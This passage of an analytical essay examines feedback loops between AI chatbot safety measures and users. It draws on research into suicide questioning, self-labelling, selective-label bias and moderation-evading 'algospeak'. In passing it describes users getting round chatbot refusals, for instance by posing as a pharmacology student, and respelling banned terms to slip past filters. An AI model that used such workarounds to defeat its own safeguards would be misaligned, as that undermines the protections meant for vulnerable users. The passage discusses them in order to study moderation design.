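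The loop is easiest to imagine for someone like the nineteen-year-old. As labelling theorists would expect, he could find a group of jailbreakers on the evening of his ban and tell them about it, and they might well be impressed. But he could just as easily have joined the group first, learned from it how to get round the chatbot's refusals, and been banned as a result.

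## Does being treated as vulnerable help people, silence them or change them?

Few people would take pride in being treated as vulnerable, although some boast of being jailbreakers. Services treat users as vulnerable to help them, and this may well work. But it could also teach people to keep their troubles to themselves, or convince them that they are more fragile than they had thought. Medical researchers have tested fairly thoroughly whether asking people about suicide harms them. The evidence on whether people become less open comes mainly from interviews with a handful of chatbot users, and the evidence on whether they see themselves differently comes from psychology experiments that did not involve AI services.

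### Does asking about suicide do harm?

Three reviews found that, on average, asking people about suicide did not give them the idea. Clinicians, researchers and ethics committees have long worried that it might. If they were right, a chatbot that asked a gloomy user about suicide could cause the suicidal thoughts it was checking for.

*On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) combined 13 articles and found no significant iatrogenic harm, meaning harm caused by treatment or assessment. In *What's the harm in asking?*, Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier reviewed 17 studies and pooled eight that compared people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who were not. Asking had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-injury or distress. In *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018)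 found small benefits across 18 studies. Suicidal thoughts fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower. If 10 in 100 participants would otherwise have shown suicidal behaviour, that reduction would lower the number to about 7.

The benefit is less certain than the lack of harm. Some of these results compare the same people before and after, and people who join a study at a bad time often feel better later anyway. The three reviews probably also share many studies, so they aren't independent confirmations. Cappelli and colleagues want more trials with a low risk of bias before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

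Some people can also react badly even when the group's average does not get worse. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, sent questions about mood and suicidal thoughts four times a day for three weeks to 82 people who had recently been suicidal. Their mood ratings did not get worse, and 69% later described the experience as positive. But 22% said it had worsened their mood, and 18% said it had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report such effects. Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people from a similar study. Some said the prompts had occasionally triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts, though there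 was no evidence that the prompts had led anyone to act on them.

The participants in Kivelä's study had agreed to the questions, had drawn up a safety plan with a researcher, and knew that their doctor had been informed. Chatbot users usually have none of these safeguards. Even if asking does no harm, it may not help. *Does Suicide Risk Screening…Actually Reduce Suicide?* (Smith, 2023) summarises a systematic review which found that screening for suicide risk, followed by various kinds of help, did not reduce suicidal thoughts or attempts. It might have increased attempts, but the evidence was very limited.

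### From a question to a helpline number

All of this research is about asking, but a service can show someone a crisis number without asking anything. The reviews therefore support a chatbot that asks the carer whether he is thinking of harming himself and then listens to his reply. They provide much less evidence about a chatbot that refuses to answer his question about morphine and gives him a phone number.

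A trial on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline comes closer. About 3,800 people a month take its anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. Around 70% score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people who scored above the threshold and had little intention of making contact, and asked them why. Half then saw the standard advice, and the other half saw a message that addressed their particular reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help.

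The tailored message made no significant difference to whether people clicked through to the helpline. Of those who finished the trial, 33.1% clicked through after the tailored message and 35.7% after the standard one. People who saw the tailored message said they were slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, but it is anonymous, so nobody could check whether they did. More than a third of participants dropped out before the end.

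Still, about a third of these reluctant people did follow the link. Every group in the trial got a link, so the trial can't show how many would have found the helpline by themselves. The most common reason for not wanting to talk, which 27% gave, was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough". These people had severe suicidal thoughts, so a chatbot that told them their situation was serious would be correcting a mistake.

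*Beyond the Single Turn* quotes a man who eventually felt helped in this way. He thought of ChatGPT as a friend, and was angry and sad when it stopped talking to him and told him to seek help. Looking back, he said that it "did the right thing" and that he wished he had listened earlier. He also called himself lucky because he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. This is only one case, but it is a reason to be wary of studies that ask people how they feel straight after a refusal.

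### Reasons to stop talking

*Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 32 people who had used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. Only 13 of the users had received a refusal themselves when seeking support. Both groups read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological effects from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The professionals gave an average of 4.07 and the users 3.64, both close to the neutral score of 4, but ratings varied widely, particularly among users. Across both groups, people expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the short-term ones (3.49). This fits the man's change of heart, but it was a prediction about a written scenario, and nobody followed real users for months.

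The scenarios probably made refusals look worse than they usually are. To find material for them, the researchers searched Reddit and the news with terms such as "refuse", "deny" and "stopped working". They kept 18 of the 2,791 results (11 news articles and seven social media posts) and based seven scenarios on them. As with the forum complaints about cyber abuse warnings, satisfied users had little reason to post, and the researchers acknowledge this bias.

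They then interviewed six users and ten professionals, and divided the experience of a refusal into five phases.

| Phase | What a user described | What a professional thought |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations form | Press articles about chatbot friendships led one man to see ChatGPT as a friend | Doctors and patients have settled boundaries, but chatbots and users don't |
| The chatbot refuses | A man said that one drink now made him tired, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor | A clinician would ask what the person was looking for |
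| The wording sinks in | One woman found a gentle change of subject harder to spot than a plain refusal | Someone who already feels hopeless may decide that even the AI doesn't want to help |
| The chatbot refers the user elsewhere | Advice to take a walk outside can upset people with disabilities | Referral is safer than letting an AI handle a crisis |
| The user deals with the aftermath | One person accepted that the machine was trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help | A therapist can rebuild trust, which an AI may not manage |

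Several users described feelings that could well make people disclose less. The man who mentioned the drink had liked talking to a chatbot because he could be honest without worrying what anyone thought. After the refusal, he felt it was no longer on his side and wondered what the company might do with his information. Another user felt ashamed when a chatbot told her she had brought up something inappropriate. She was also afraid of the referral itself, because a call to the American crisis line 988 can lead to a police visit. She said the line had once checked her location.

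These are good reasons to stop confiding in chatbots, but none of the users quoted said they had stopped altogether. The clearest description of silence came from a therapist, who said that when she has to report that a client is suicidal, the client may think, "Now, I'm not going to tell you anything." She can then try to repair the relationship over the following weeks.

Human clinicians can also discourage disclosure by the way they phrase questions. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* examined conversations in emergency departments. Patients disclosed self-harm in 8% of cases when the question invited a "no" (such as "You're not thinking of hurting yourself?") and in 65% when it invited a "yes". Some of this gap may exist because clinicians ask questions that invite a "yes" when a patient already seems suicidal. But many patients who said "no" to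 a question that invited it seemed disengaged or unconvinced by their own answer.

A company that sees few disclosures of suicidal thoughts can't assume that its refusals have silenced people. Many people never volunteer such thoughts to anyone. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* found that a model for estimating people's need for support from their own words did better when researchers had explicitly asked about suicide. Other people use coded language. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* describes a list of over 1,300 search terms that prompted Tumblr to offer people help, including "sewer-slide" for suicide and "s3lf h@rm". These spellings may be attempts to get round filters, but they could also be jokes or slang.

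### Could silence become evidence?

In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue that such silence can sustain the label that caused it. They focus on relational use of AI, meaning long, personal conversations that matter to the user. In their account, companies, regulators and clinicians treat this use as abnormal, and users learn to hide it. Researchers then see little of it, so it looks marginal or unwarranted, and companies design products that make relational use harder. Bye and Kuhlmann call this a self-validating loop and cite Hacking's work on looping. If they are right, all three links of a looping effect are present.

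The first step is fairly well supported. OpenAI's published rules require its models to avoid language that could make users emotionally reliant on them, and OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots. But a company can worry about emotional reliance without thinking that every personal conversation is unhealthy.

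There is much less evidence that users censor themselves. Bye and Kuhlmann cite a philosophical article on silencing from 2011, long before ChatGPT. They also cite experiments in which AI users expected, and received, harsher judgements of their competence and motivation, and in which people paid to punish others for relying on AI. Such reactions give people a reason to hide that they use AI, but the experiments don't show that people with chatbot friends talk less about those friendships. Bye and Kuhlmann list measures of self-censorship among the tools researchers still need.

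The third step is that institutions then cite the absence as proof, but Bye and Kuhlmann give no example. The closest case is OpenAI's practice of reporting a fall in certain responses as a safety improvement, but those responses came from the model, not from users.

As for the last step, chatbots do discourage long conversations. ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks, and providers advise them to start a new chat when the old one gets long. But Bye and Kuhlmann also explain that long conversations cost more to run, so a company could make the same choices to save money, without having any opinion about its users.

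The loop is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but only one of its steps has good evidence. It is also hard to refute, because Bye and Kuhlmann attribute gaps in the evidence to the system they describe. Accounts of people using chatbots in this way would be scarce if many users were hiding it, but also if few people did it. Counting that scarcity as support for the theory repeats the fault they find in the institutions. An anonymous survey of how people use chatbots and whom they have told could help distinguish these explanations.

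The strongest reason for caution about relational use is the harm that some people in crisis have suffered. Bye and Kuhlmann list these harms and don't dispute them. They include delusions reinforced by long conversations, suicidal crises, and the death of a child that has been linked to sustained chatbot use. Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. Someone whose delusion a chatbot is reinforcing may sincerely say that he isn't confused and that the conversations help him. A person with a harmless attachment would say the same, so a service can't rely on such accounts alone, though they matter.

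Bye and Kuhlmann accept that nobody has a settled method for telling these cases apart. They want better methods so that services needn't presume everyone is at risk, and they point out that doctors screen individual patients for opioid dependence. Individual screening may be fairer than a blanket rule, but, like personalised moderation, it would attach more labels to individual people, and some of those labels would be wrong.

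### When a label changes what people notice

Being treated as vulnerable might also change how people understand their own feelings. In 2023, the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the prevalence inflation hypothesis, that efforts to raise awareness of mental health may increase the number of problems people report. Andrews and Foulkes (2026), in *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions*, describe two ways this could happen. People may recognise real symptoms they would previously have kept to themselves, which is a benefit, or they may interpret mild distress as a sign of disorder. They stress that the hypothesis still needs testing.

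Both of these could raise the count without making anyone feel worse. Sandra and Inzlicht (2026), in *Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm*, connect a further step in the hypothesis with Hacking's work. A student who decides that her nerves are an anxiety disorder may start to avoid parties and presentations. She then gets less practice at coping with them and becomes more anxious, so the label has changed her. If many people do the same, reported anxiety rises and prompts more awareness campaigns, which completes the loop.

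Sandra and Inzlicht review experiments that support parts of this sequence:

- People who learned a broader definition of trauma were more likely to say that they had experienced one.
- Presenting anxiety as normal and common, which sounds reassuring, led more people to diagnose themselves with it.
- When researchers presented mild, ambiguous experiences as signs of undiagnosed ADHD, healthy people diagnosed themselves with the condition, and the belief lasted at least a week.
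- After learning about the harms of loneliness, people felt lonelier and sadder when they had spent time alone.

Trigger warnings are perhaps the closest parallel to a chatbot's safety messages. In a review of 12 studies, people who received a warning were more anxious before they saw distressing material, and the warning often did not reduce their distress afterwards.

The evidence on coping is weaker. Sandra and Inzlicht cite research in which people who labelled themselves as depressed coped less well and were more likely to expect the worst. But people who cope badly may also be quicker to conclude that they are depressed. Sandra and Inzlicht say none of the longer studies they review tested whether labels and symptoms reinforce each other over time.

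Those longer studies mostly took place in schools, where whole classes learned techniques from therapy. Andrews and Foulkes report that about 9% of the group programmes in one review had at least one negative effect, rising to 33% when only high-quality studies were counted. Some pupils may have got worse. Others may have become more aware of their feelings and answered the questionnaires differently without getting worse.

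Awareness campaigns also do good. *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts*, by Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues, reviews both sides of the evidence. According to a clinical psychologist's summary in National Elf Service's *Mental health awareness*, several campaigns reduced stigma, and awareness appeared to encourage people to seek help. The psychologist also warns that many of the studies were small or of low quality, and that participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

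A rise in self-reported disorders is, on its own, poor evidence for the hypothesis. *Is the self-reporting of mental health problems sensitive to public stigma* compared English regions between 2009 and 2019 and found no support for the idea that self-reported disorders had increased because stigma had fallen. Overinterpretation could still explain part of the increase, since people can reinterpret their feelings whether or not stigma changes, but some of it may be a real increase in illness.

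### "Emotional reliance" and "AI psychosis"

Nobody appears to have tested whether "emotional reliance" or "AI psychosis" has the same effects as the labels in these experiments. "Emotional reliance" seems more likely to, because it is vague and describes something many people have felt. A woman who has talked to a chatbot every evening since her divorce might read an article about emotional reliance, get a reminder to take a break, and start to watch herself for signs of dependence. She might then ring a friend instead, as OpenAI presumably hopes, or she might decide that she can't manage without the chatbot and use it more.

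"AI psychosis" is an informal name for delusions that develop or get worse during long conversations with a chatbot. People who are certain of a delusion will probably reject the label, so it may have more effect on healthy people who use chatbots a lot and begin to worry. Admitting to AI psychosis is also frightening. If Hacking was right that patients talked less about hallucinations once they feared a diagnosis of schizophrenia, this label might silence people more than it changes how they see themselves.

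In 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model to which some users had become strongly attached. Bye and Kuhlmann say that the decision affected an estimated 800,000 people and caused a significant public backlash. The users who objected said they knew what they had been talking to and minded losing it because the conversations mattered to them. Bye and Kuhlmann complain that commentators then treated the protests as a symptom of dependence. TechCrunch, for example, wrote in a headline that the backlash showed "How Dangerous AI Companions Can Be".

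If protest counts as a symptom, users can't dispute the label without seeming to confirm it. But people who really were dependent on GPT-4o would also have been distressed to lose it, so the backlash fits both views. The figure of 800,000 is an estimate of how many people the decision affected. Far fewer may have objected, and those who protested in public may not have been typical. This account also comes from two critics of how institutions treat such users.

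In September 2025, OpenAI began moving sensitive messages to a different model, which singles out individual users in a way that withdrawing a model from everyone does not. Bye and Kuhlmann also object to this practice, but they don't survey how users reacted. One of the interviews in *Beyond the Single Turn* may describe such a switch. A woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual when "suddenly the safety model pops up". It told her that it couldn't break curses for her. She may have meant any safety filter, and the interview doesn't establish which model wrote the reply. She found such responses insulting and tried Gemini instead, but nothing she said suggests that she had begun to think of herself as vulnerable.

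## How does changed behaviour reach the next classifier?

The woman who took her question about a prayer to Gemini also changed ChatGPT's data slightly, because whatever she asked Gemini is missing from it. People can affect a company's next classifier by what they write, by staying silent or by leaving. The size of the effect depends on how the company collects and labels its training examples. Outsiders can rarely observe this process inside an AI company, so the most detailed evidence comes from a mathematical model of policing and from studies of social media.

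### From a conversation to a training example

A company that retrains a safety classifier on its own traffic goes through roughly five steps, and the carer's behaviour could affect the result at each.

The company first picks a sample of messages to label, because a service with a billion users has too many to label them all. A random sample would contain very few dangerous messages, so the company has a reason to favour those that the current classifier scored as high or borderline. The carer's first question about morphine would probably be included, but his second, in which he poses as a pharmacology student, might score too low.

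Next, the old classifier and blocklists flag some of the sampled messages for closer attention. The old classifier's mistakes therefore influence what the new classifier learns from.

People or a larger model then assign labels. A reviewer who sees only the carer's second message will probably take him for a student, and one who also sees the first may take him for an abuser.

Policy staff review puzzling cases and revise the written definitions. If they notice many people claiming to be students right after a refusal, they may add such claims to the official signs of misuse. The category would then include a habit that the old classifier produced.

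Finally, engineers train the new classifier, which learns which wording tends to go with each label. Suppose 500 real pharmacology students ask about morphine, and 250 carers and 50 people who plan to misuse it pose as students after a refusal. If reviewers label all 300 impostors malicious, 37.5% of the messages that mention pharmacology will have that label, although only about 6% came from people who planned misuse.

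A company can block part of this route by training its classifier on synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model. In 2025 Anthropic described classifiers trained on permitted and forbidden requests that a model had generated from a written set of rules. If a classifier's training data is entirely synthetic, the carer's message can't get into it. But staff might still rewrite the rules after reading what users like him had sent.

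Holding the policy fixed blocks a different part of the loop, because the definition of misuse then stays the same from one classifier to the next, though users' wording can still change. Some newer classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, take the written policy as input each time they classify a message. A company can change that policy without retraining the model, so users' behaviour would mostly affect later decisions through the people who write the policy.

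AI companies have disclosed some of what they do with user traffic. In 2022 OpenAI researchers described building a moderation classifier by repeatedly choosing messages from live traffic, some at random and some by the current model's scores, for people to label. Anthropic's 2025 privacy terms allowed it to train its enforcement models on conversations flagged for safety review, even if the user had opted out of having chats used to train Claude.

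So users' behaviour can affect later classifiers. But these documents don't state what share of training examples comes from flagged users, or whether a successful appeal also corrects the label in the training data. Without these details, an outsider can't trace a change in users' behaviour to a change in a classifier.

### Five kinds of feedback

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 papers, many of them about loans, college admissions or recommendations. It found five kinds of feedback, which differ in the part of the process that an automated decision affects. The examples in this table are hypothetical cases from user safety.

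| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the service | Carers leave after a refusal, so later samples contain fewer of them |
| Individual | The person | A ban makes a curious teenager hostile, and he comes back meaning harm |
| Feature | What the classifier can see of the person | A mistaken flag stays on an account and raises its next score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Staff review only flagged accounts, so only those get a checked label |
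| Outcome | The event that the classifier predicts | An alert brings a parent home, and the crisis never happens |

The individual loop involves a real change in the person, which is the middle link of a looping effect, while gaming belongs under the feature loop. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people react strategically to get a better decision, and they distinguish students who prepare properly for college from those who only practise for the entrance exam. They add that many papers blur the two by writing equations in which people's real qualifications change, when the researchers often mean only the visible ones. A company could easily make the same mistake when interpreting its logs, because users who stop mentioning dark moods may be feeling better or may have learned what triggers the helpline number.

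Outcome feedback can make a good classifier look bad. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff give the high-risk patients extra care, which keeps some of them well, so the predictions for those patients turn out to be wrong. Fybish and Susnjak call this self-negating feedback.

Suppose ChatGPT correctly alerts the parents of 100 teenagers in danger, and 60 of the parents prevent a crisis. If OpenAI judged its alerts by whether a crisis followed, the 60 successes would enter the training data as false positives. The next classifier would then treat the same warning signs as less serious.

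Feedback can also be self-fulfilling. For example, a model predicts that a patient will die, so the doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies. The death then counts as evidence that the model was right, and nobody finds out whether the patient could have lived with treatment.

Feedback can drive a group of users away, but it can also correct a system's errors. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations of an online platform, users left if they got no suitable recommendations, and their replacements tended to resemble the users who had stayed. One group shrank from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89. In another simulation, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, and the group's clicks gradually corrected the estimate. A safety service could improve in the same way if months of harmless conversation lowered the score of someone it had wrongly flagged.

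By Pagan and colleagues' definition, retraining alone doesn't create a model loop. If a company added conversations to the training data regardless of what the classifier had decided about them, there would be no model loop, though the other four loops could still be present.

### Finding crime where the police are

The model loop is easy to overlook because it can happen even when nobody's behaviour changes. It produces selective labels, which are training data that include the true outcome only for cases the system selected for examination. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple mathematical model to show how badly this can go wrong when software sends police to the places with the most recorded crime.

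In the model, a police force has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the police draw a ball, send the officer to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. At first the model leaves out crimes that residents report, so any crime in the neighbourhood the officer doesn't visit that day goes unrecorded.

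Even if the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run mix depends partly on chance and partly on the balls it started with, so it doesn't settle at half red and half black. A force that began with twice as many records from A would, on average, keep sending two-thirds of its patrols there.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. The probability that the next new ball is black is

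(black balls × 0.11) ÷ (red balls × 0.10 + black balls × 0.11).

When half the balls in the urn are black, 52.4% of the new balls are black. That figure rises to 62.3% when the urn is 60% black, and to 90.8% when it is 90% black. Because the new balls always include a slightly larger share of black than the urn does, the urn's share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets practically all the patrols, although its crime rate would justify only 52.4% of them.

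The researchers then ran the model with past police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. For the two areas with the most records, the estimates justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, but the model ended up sending all of them there. PredPol, a commercial system that police forces were using at the time, did not settle on the right share either, and its predictions varied wildly from one simulated year to another. All of the patrols in these tests were simulated.

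Reports from residents help a good deal, because people can call the police from a neighbourhood without a patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the study's formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. But this assumes that people in both areas report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues point out that real reports are noisy and vary by area and type of crime.

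Their correction is to discard some of what the officer finds. After the officer discovers a crime, the police draw a second ball, and they add a ball for the crime only if its colour differs from that of the second ball. If 90% of the balls are red, they discard 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. When crime rates are equal, the police discover nine times as many crimes in A but keep a tenth of them, compared with nine-tenths in B, so on average both areas add the same number of balls. Weighting each discovery by how rarely the police visit the area would have a similar effect without wasting data. In the simulations, the corrected urn converged on the true crime rates, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around roughly the right values.

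On an AI service, human reviewers take the place of the patrols. Suppose crime novelists and accountants are equally likely to plan violence, but the classifier sends nine times as many novelists as accountants for review. Reviewers will then find about nine times as many dangerous novelists as dangerous accountants. If the company treats every unreviewed account as harmless, its next classifier will learn to treat writing about murder as a sign of danger.

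The company could correct this by giving each dangerous accountant nine times the weight, but only if reviewers see some accountants. If they never open an account that scored below the threshold, the company has nothing to reweight, which is one argument for auditing some accounts at random.

Unlike the police, a company can go back to conversations it missed, for as long as it keeps them. This would leave fewer accounts unexamined, but reviewers still wouldn't know what a refused user would have done with an answer.

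Ensign and colleagues' model contains only part of the last of the three links in a looping effect. Decisions affect the data, but nobody in either neighbourhood learns of the patrols or behaves differently because of them. A classifier can therefore become badly wrong about people without any looping effect, so finding a distorted classifier is not evidence that one has occurred.

### Respelled hashtags on Instagram

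The nearest thing to a complete loop in content moderation began around April 2012, when Instagram banned hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Users started to spell them differently. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) describes a study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues of the new spellings. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues used the same data to work out who was driving the change in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017).

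Chancellor and colleagues collected 6.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They found 17 hashtags that Instagram had banned or put behind a warning, and 672 respellings of them. About 2.4 million posts contained at least one of these hashtags, and roughly half of those posts contained a respelling.

Stewart and colleagues counted the characters a person would have to add, remove or replace to produce each respelling. "Anarexia" is one change away from "anorexia", and "anoreksya" is three. After the ban, respellings became more common, and those with three or four changes increased the most.

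To check whether Instagram's ban caused the respellings, the researchers compared Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted these hashtags. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes in data that a system causes from changes with outside causes, such as an ageing population. A general fashion for odd spellings would be an outside cause, and it should have affected Twitter too. But only 15% of the 4,043 sampled tweets contained a respelling, compared with 52% of the Instagram posts. After the ban, the share rose by 13 percentage points on Instagram and did not change significantly on Twitter. The two sites had somewhat different users, and the Twitter sample was small, but this is fairly good evidence that the ban caused the respelling.

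The effects on engagement and severity are less clear. Chancellor and colleagues found that posts with respelled hashtags received more engagement. After accounting for differences between members, Stewart and colleagues found that posts with more heavily altered spellings got slightly more likes but not significantly more comments. Some of the extra engagement may therefore have been due to who was posting.

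Posts with respellings also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the larger community of people with eating disorders. According to the headline of the Georgia Tech article, banning words "Makes It Worse". Comparing two groups of posts can't show this, because the people who respelled their hashtags may have been more unwell before the ban.

The community's membership was also changing. Stewart and colleagues found that newcomers, defined as people within ten weeks of their first post under these hashtags, used the most extreme spellings. The longer members stayed, the more they drifted back towards ordinary spelling, even as the community as a whole moved further from it. This is not what one would expect if the ban had gradually made each member's spelling more extreme.

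But Stewart and colleagues suggest that some newcomers could have been banned users who had opened new accounts and chosen stranger spellings to avoid another ban. In that case the same people did change their spellings, but the researchers counted them as different people. They also suggest that new members may have wanted to prove they belonged or hoped to claim a hashtag as their own. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations because they could not link one account to another or see when a person had first joined Instagram.

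Members who never posted about suicide may also have been more likely to leave, which would raise the share of members who had posted about it even if no one got worse.

The Instagram evidence for the three links is uneven. The ban clearly reached users, since they worked around it, but it applied to hashtags, and we can only guess whether members felt that Instagram was judging them. Stewart and colleagues observed the new spellings that users adopted after the ban, but any change in the people themselves is an inference. They did not track how Instagram revised its list in response, so the last link is also an inference.

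*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how changed behaviour might reach the next classifier. When platforms ban particular terms, users invent substitutes, and some of the meaning moves into sounds and pictures that a text filter can't read. Images of deer and fawns, for example, have become a way to romanticise being frail and malnourished. Because once-innocent material can come to promote eating disorders, moderators who want to keep up have to revise what they count as harmful. That would complete a loop in the category's definition. But the paper describes this process to argue for better datasets, and it doesn't measure how often bans lead to new codes or how often new codes lead to revised rules.

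### Words that outlive the filter

Respelled hashtags are an early example of algospeak, the wording that people adopt to avoid automated moderation. People can change their wording almost immediately. Roblox's chat filter replaces forbidden words with hash marks, so users can see when it has acted. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) gives examples of users who, after part of an insult was filtered, replaced the missing word with an abbreviation such as "b".

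These examples are direct evidence for the first link, although the filter was classifying a word rather than a person. The users changed only their wording and still meant the insult, so this is gaming. The chats don't show whether Roblox later adjusted its filter. Blocking the letter "b" would stop a few insults but also many innocent messages.

Other substitutes last much longer. In WILL's *From cool to selfie to slay*, an interview on an Illinois public radio station, the linguist Adam Aleksic traces "unalive" (which can mean "kill" or "die by suicide") to a 2013 Spider-Man meme. The word reappeared in a Roblox meme in 2018. People who discussed mental health on TikTok then took it up because, Aleksic says, the platform suppresses videos that use the word "kill". Reuters' *Algospeak*, a 2025 interview with Aleksic, reports that such words are now spreading offline, where there is no filter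 to avoid.

If changed behaviour alters what a word indicates about the person using it, Fybish and Susnjak would call that a concept shift. When "unalive" was mainly a way to get past TikTok's moderation, it was a fairly good sign that someone was trying to avoid a filter. A teenager who types it to a chatbot today may just be using the word his friends use. A classifier that treats "unalive" as evasion would misjudge him, but one that ignores the word could miss a suicidal user. The use of "unalive" is well documented, but its effect on later classifiers is an inference.

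People also avoid words that filters may not flag. *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal American Speech, describes people who avoid terms about violence, race or mental health "just in case". Researchers interviewed by the University of Illinois found that TikTok users from marginalised groups expressed the most fear of suppression. They also pointed out that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation, so it is hard to tell which of these fears are justified.

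The largest of these studies of algospeak, *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026), examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese-language videos summarising films, from 96 YouTube channels. Most of the channels also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao looked for captions in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters, much as an English caption might use "p0l1ce" for "police", and used GPT-4o to help compile a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms.

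About 80% of the channels sometimes altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Terms for killing were altered most often, but only 5.5% of the time, so creators still wrote mostly in plain language.

Zhao argues that creators respond more to what they believe about moderation than to the moderation itself. One piece of evidence comes from Liang Li, a vice president of Douyin, who said that the platform's word restrictions apply only to e-commerce. He called it a rumour that people need a substitute for the word "money". If he was right, some creators were avoiding a filter that didn't exist, and turning off the real filters might not make them stop.

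The argument is plausible but hard to verify. Douyin has an interest in denying that it restricts ordinary speech, and China's government also censors online material. Zhao had no access to Douyin's filters and didn't ask creators what they believed. Instead, Zhao ran a sample of the captions, with the original words restored, through two commercial tools that creators use to check for sensitive terms. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words creators had altered, along with thousands they had left alone, so the tools are a poor guide to what creators were worried about.

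The YouTube videos were probably copies of Douyin videos with the captions already embedded in the picture, so words altered with one platform's rules in mind can end up in another platform's data. In Zhao's study, only the altered words were observed directly. The creators' motive, fear of moderation, is inferred, and the study did not test whether the altered words affected later filters.

Some algospeak is meant to get a correct decision from a crude system. TikTok creators have added the words "fake body" to videos of themselves in revealing clothes because they expect the system to wrongly classify them as nude. They give it false information to get the right result, much as the carer does when he claims to be a student. If a company later treated "fake body" as a sign of nudity, it would penalise people for correcting its mistake.

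On Instagram, a new spelling of a hashtag had to spread, because a hashtag is useless unless other people search for it. Chatbot users only need wording that the model can interpret, so they can invent a new excuse or euphemism every time. Their rewordings may be harder for a classifier to recognise, because thousands of other people won't be using the same ones. The conversations are also private, so outside researchers can't collect these rewordings as they collected hashtags.

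Companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic can see both the message they refused and the next one from the same account. Chancellor and colleagues had to infer what users had done from public posts, but these companies could measure how often users respond to a refusal with a new story about their job, and whether they repeat it in later conversations. The companies could then check whether the story had become a warning sign in the next classifier.

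## Does repeated retraining settle, and on what?

When a company retrains its classifier on users' reactions to the previous version, releasing the new version changes the data again. This could continue indefinitely, or the classifier could reach a point where retraining no longer changes it. Researchers study which of these happens in performative prediction, the field concerned with predictive models whose deployment changes the data they predict. The results are theorems and simulations, and none of the results below used data from an AI service.

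Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts were bound to fail because people would react to them. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one public forecast can come true, as long as the outcome doesn't jump when the forecast changes slightly. Simon's argument can be drawn as a square with the forecast along the bottom, the resulting outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Plotting the outcome for each forecast gives an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. That line has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is correct.

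This doesn't mean that a company would find the correct forecast by retraining, or that it would be a good one to have found.

### Stable models and better ones

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, extended the idea from a single forecast to a model that makes a prediction about each person. It uses four concepts. In the table, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and ℓ(z; θ) for its error on one example z.

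| Concept | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution map | The data that appear once a given model is in use | D(θ) |
| Performative risk | A model's average error on the data that its own use produces | PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ) |
| Performatively stable model | The best fit to the data that its own use produces | θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ*) |
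| Performatively optimal model | The model with the lowest performative risk | θ minimises PR(θ) |

"Risk" here means prediction error and has nothing to do with danger.

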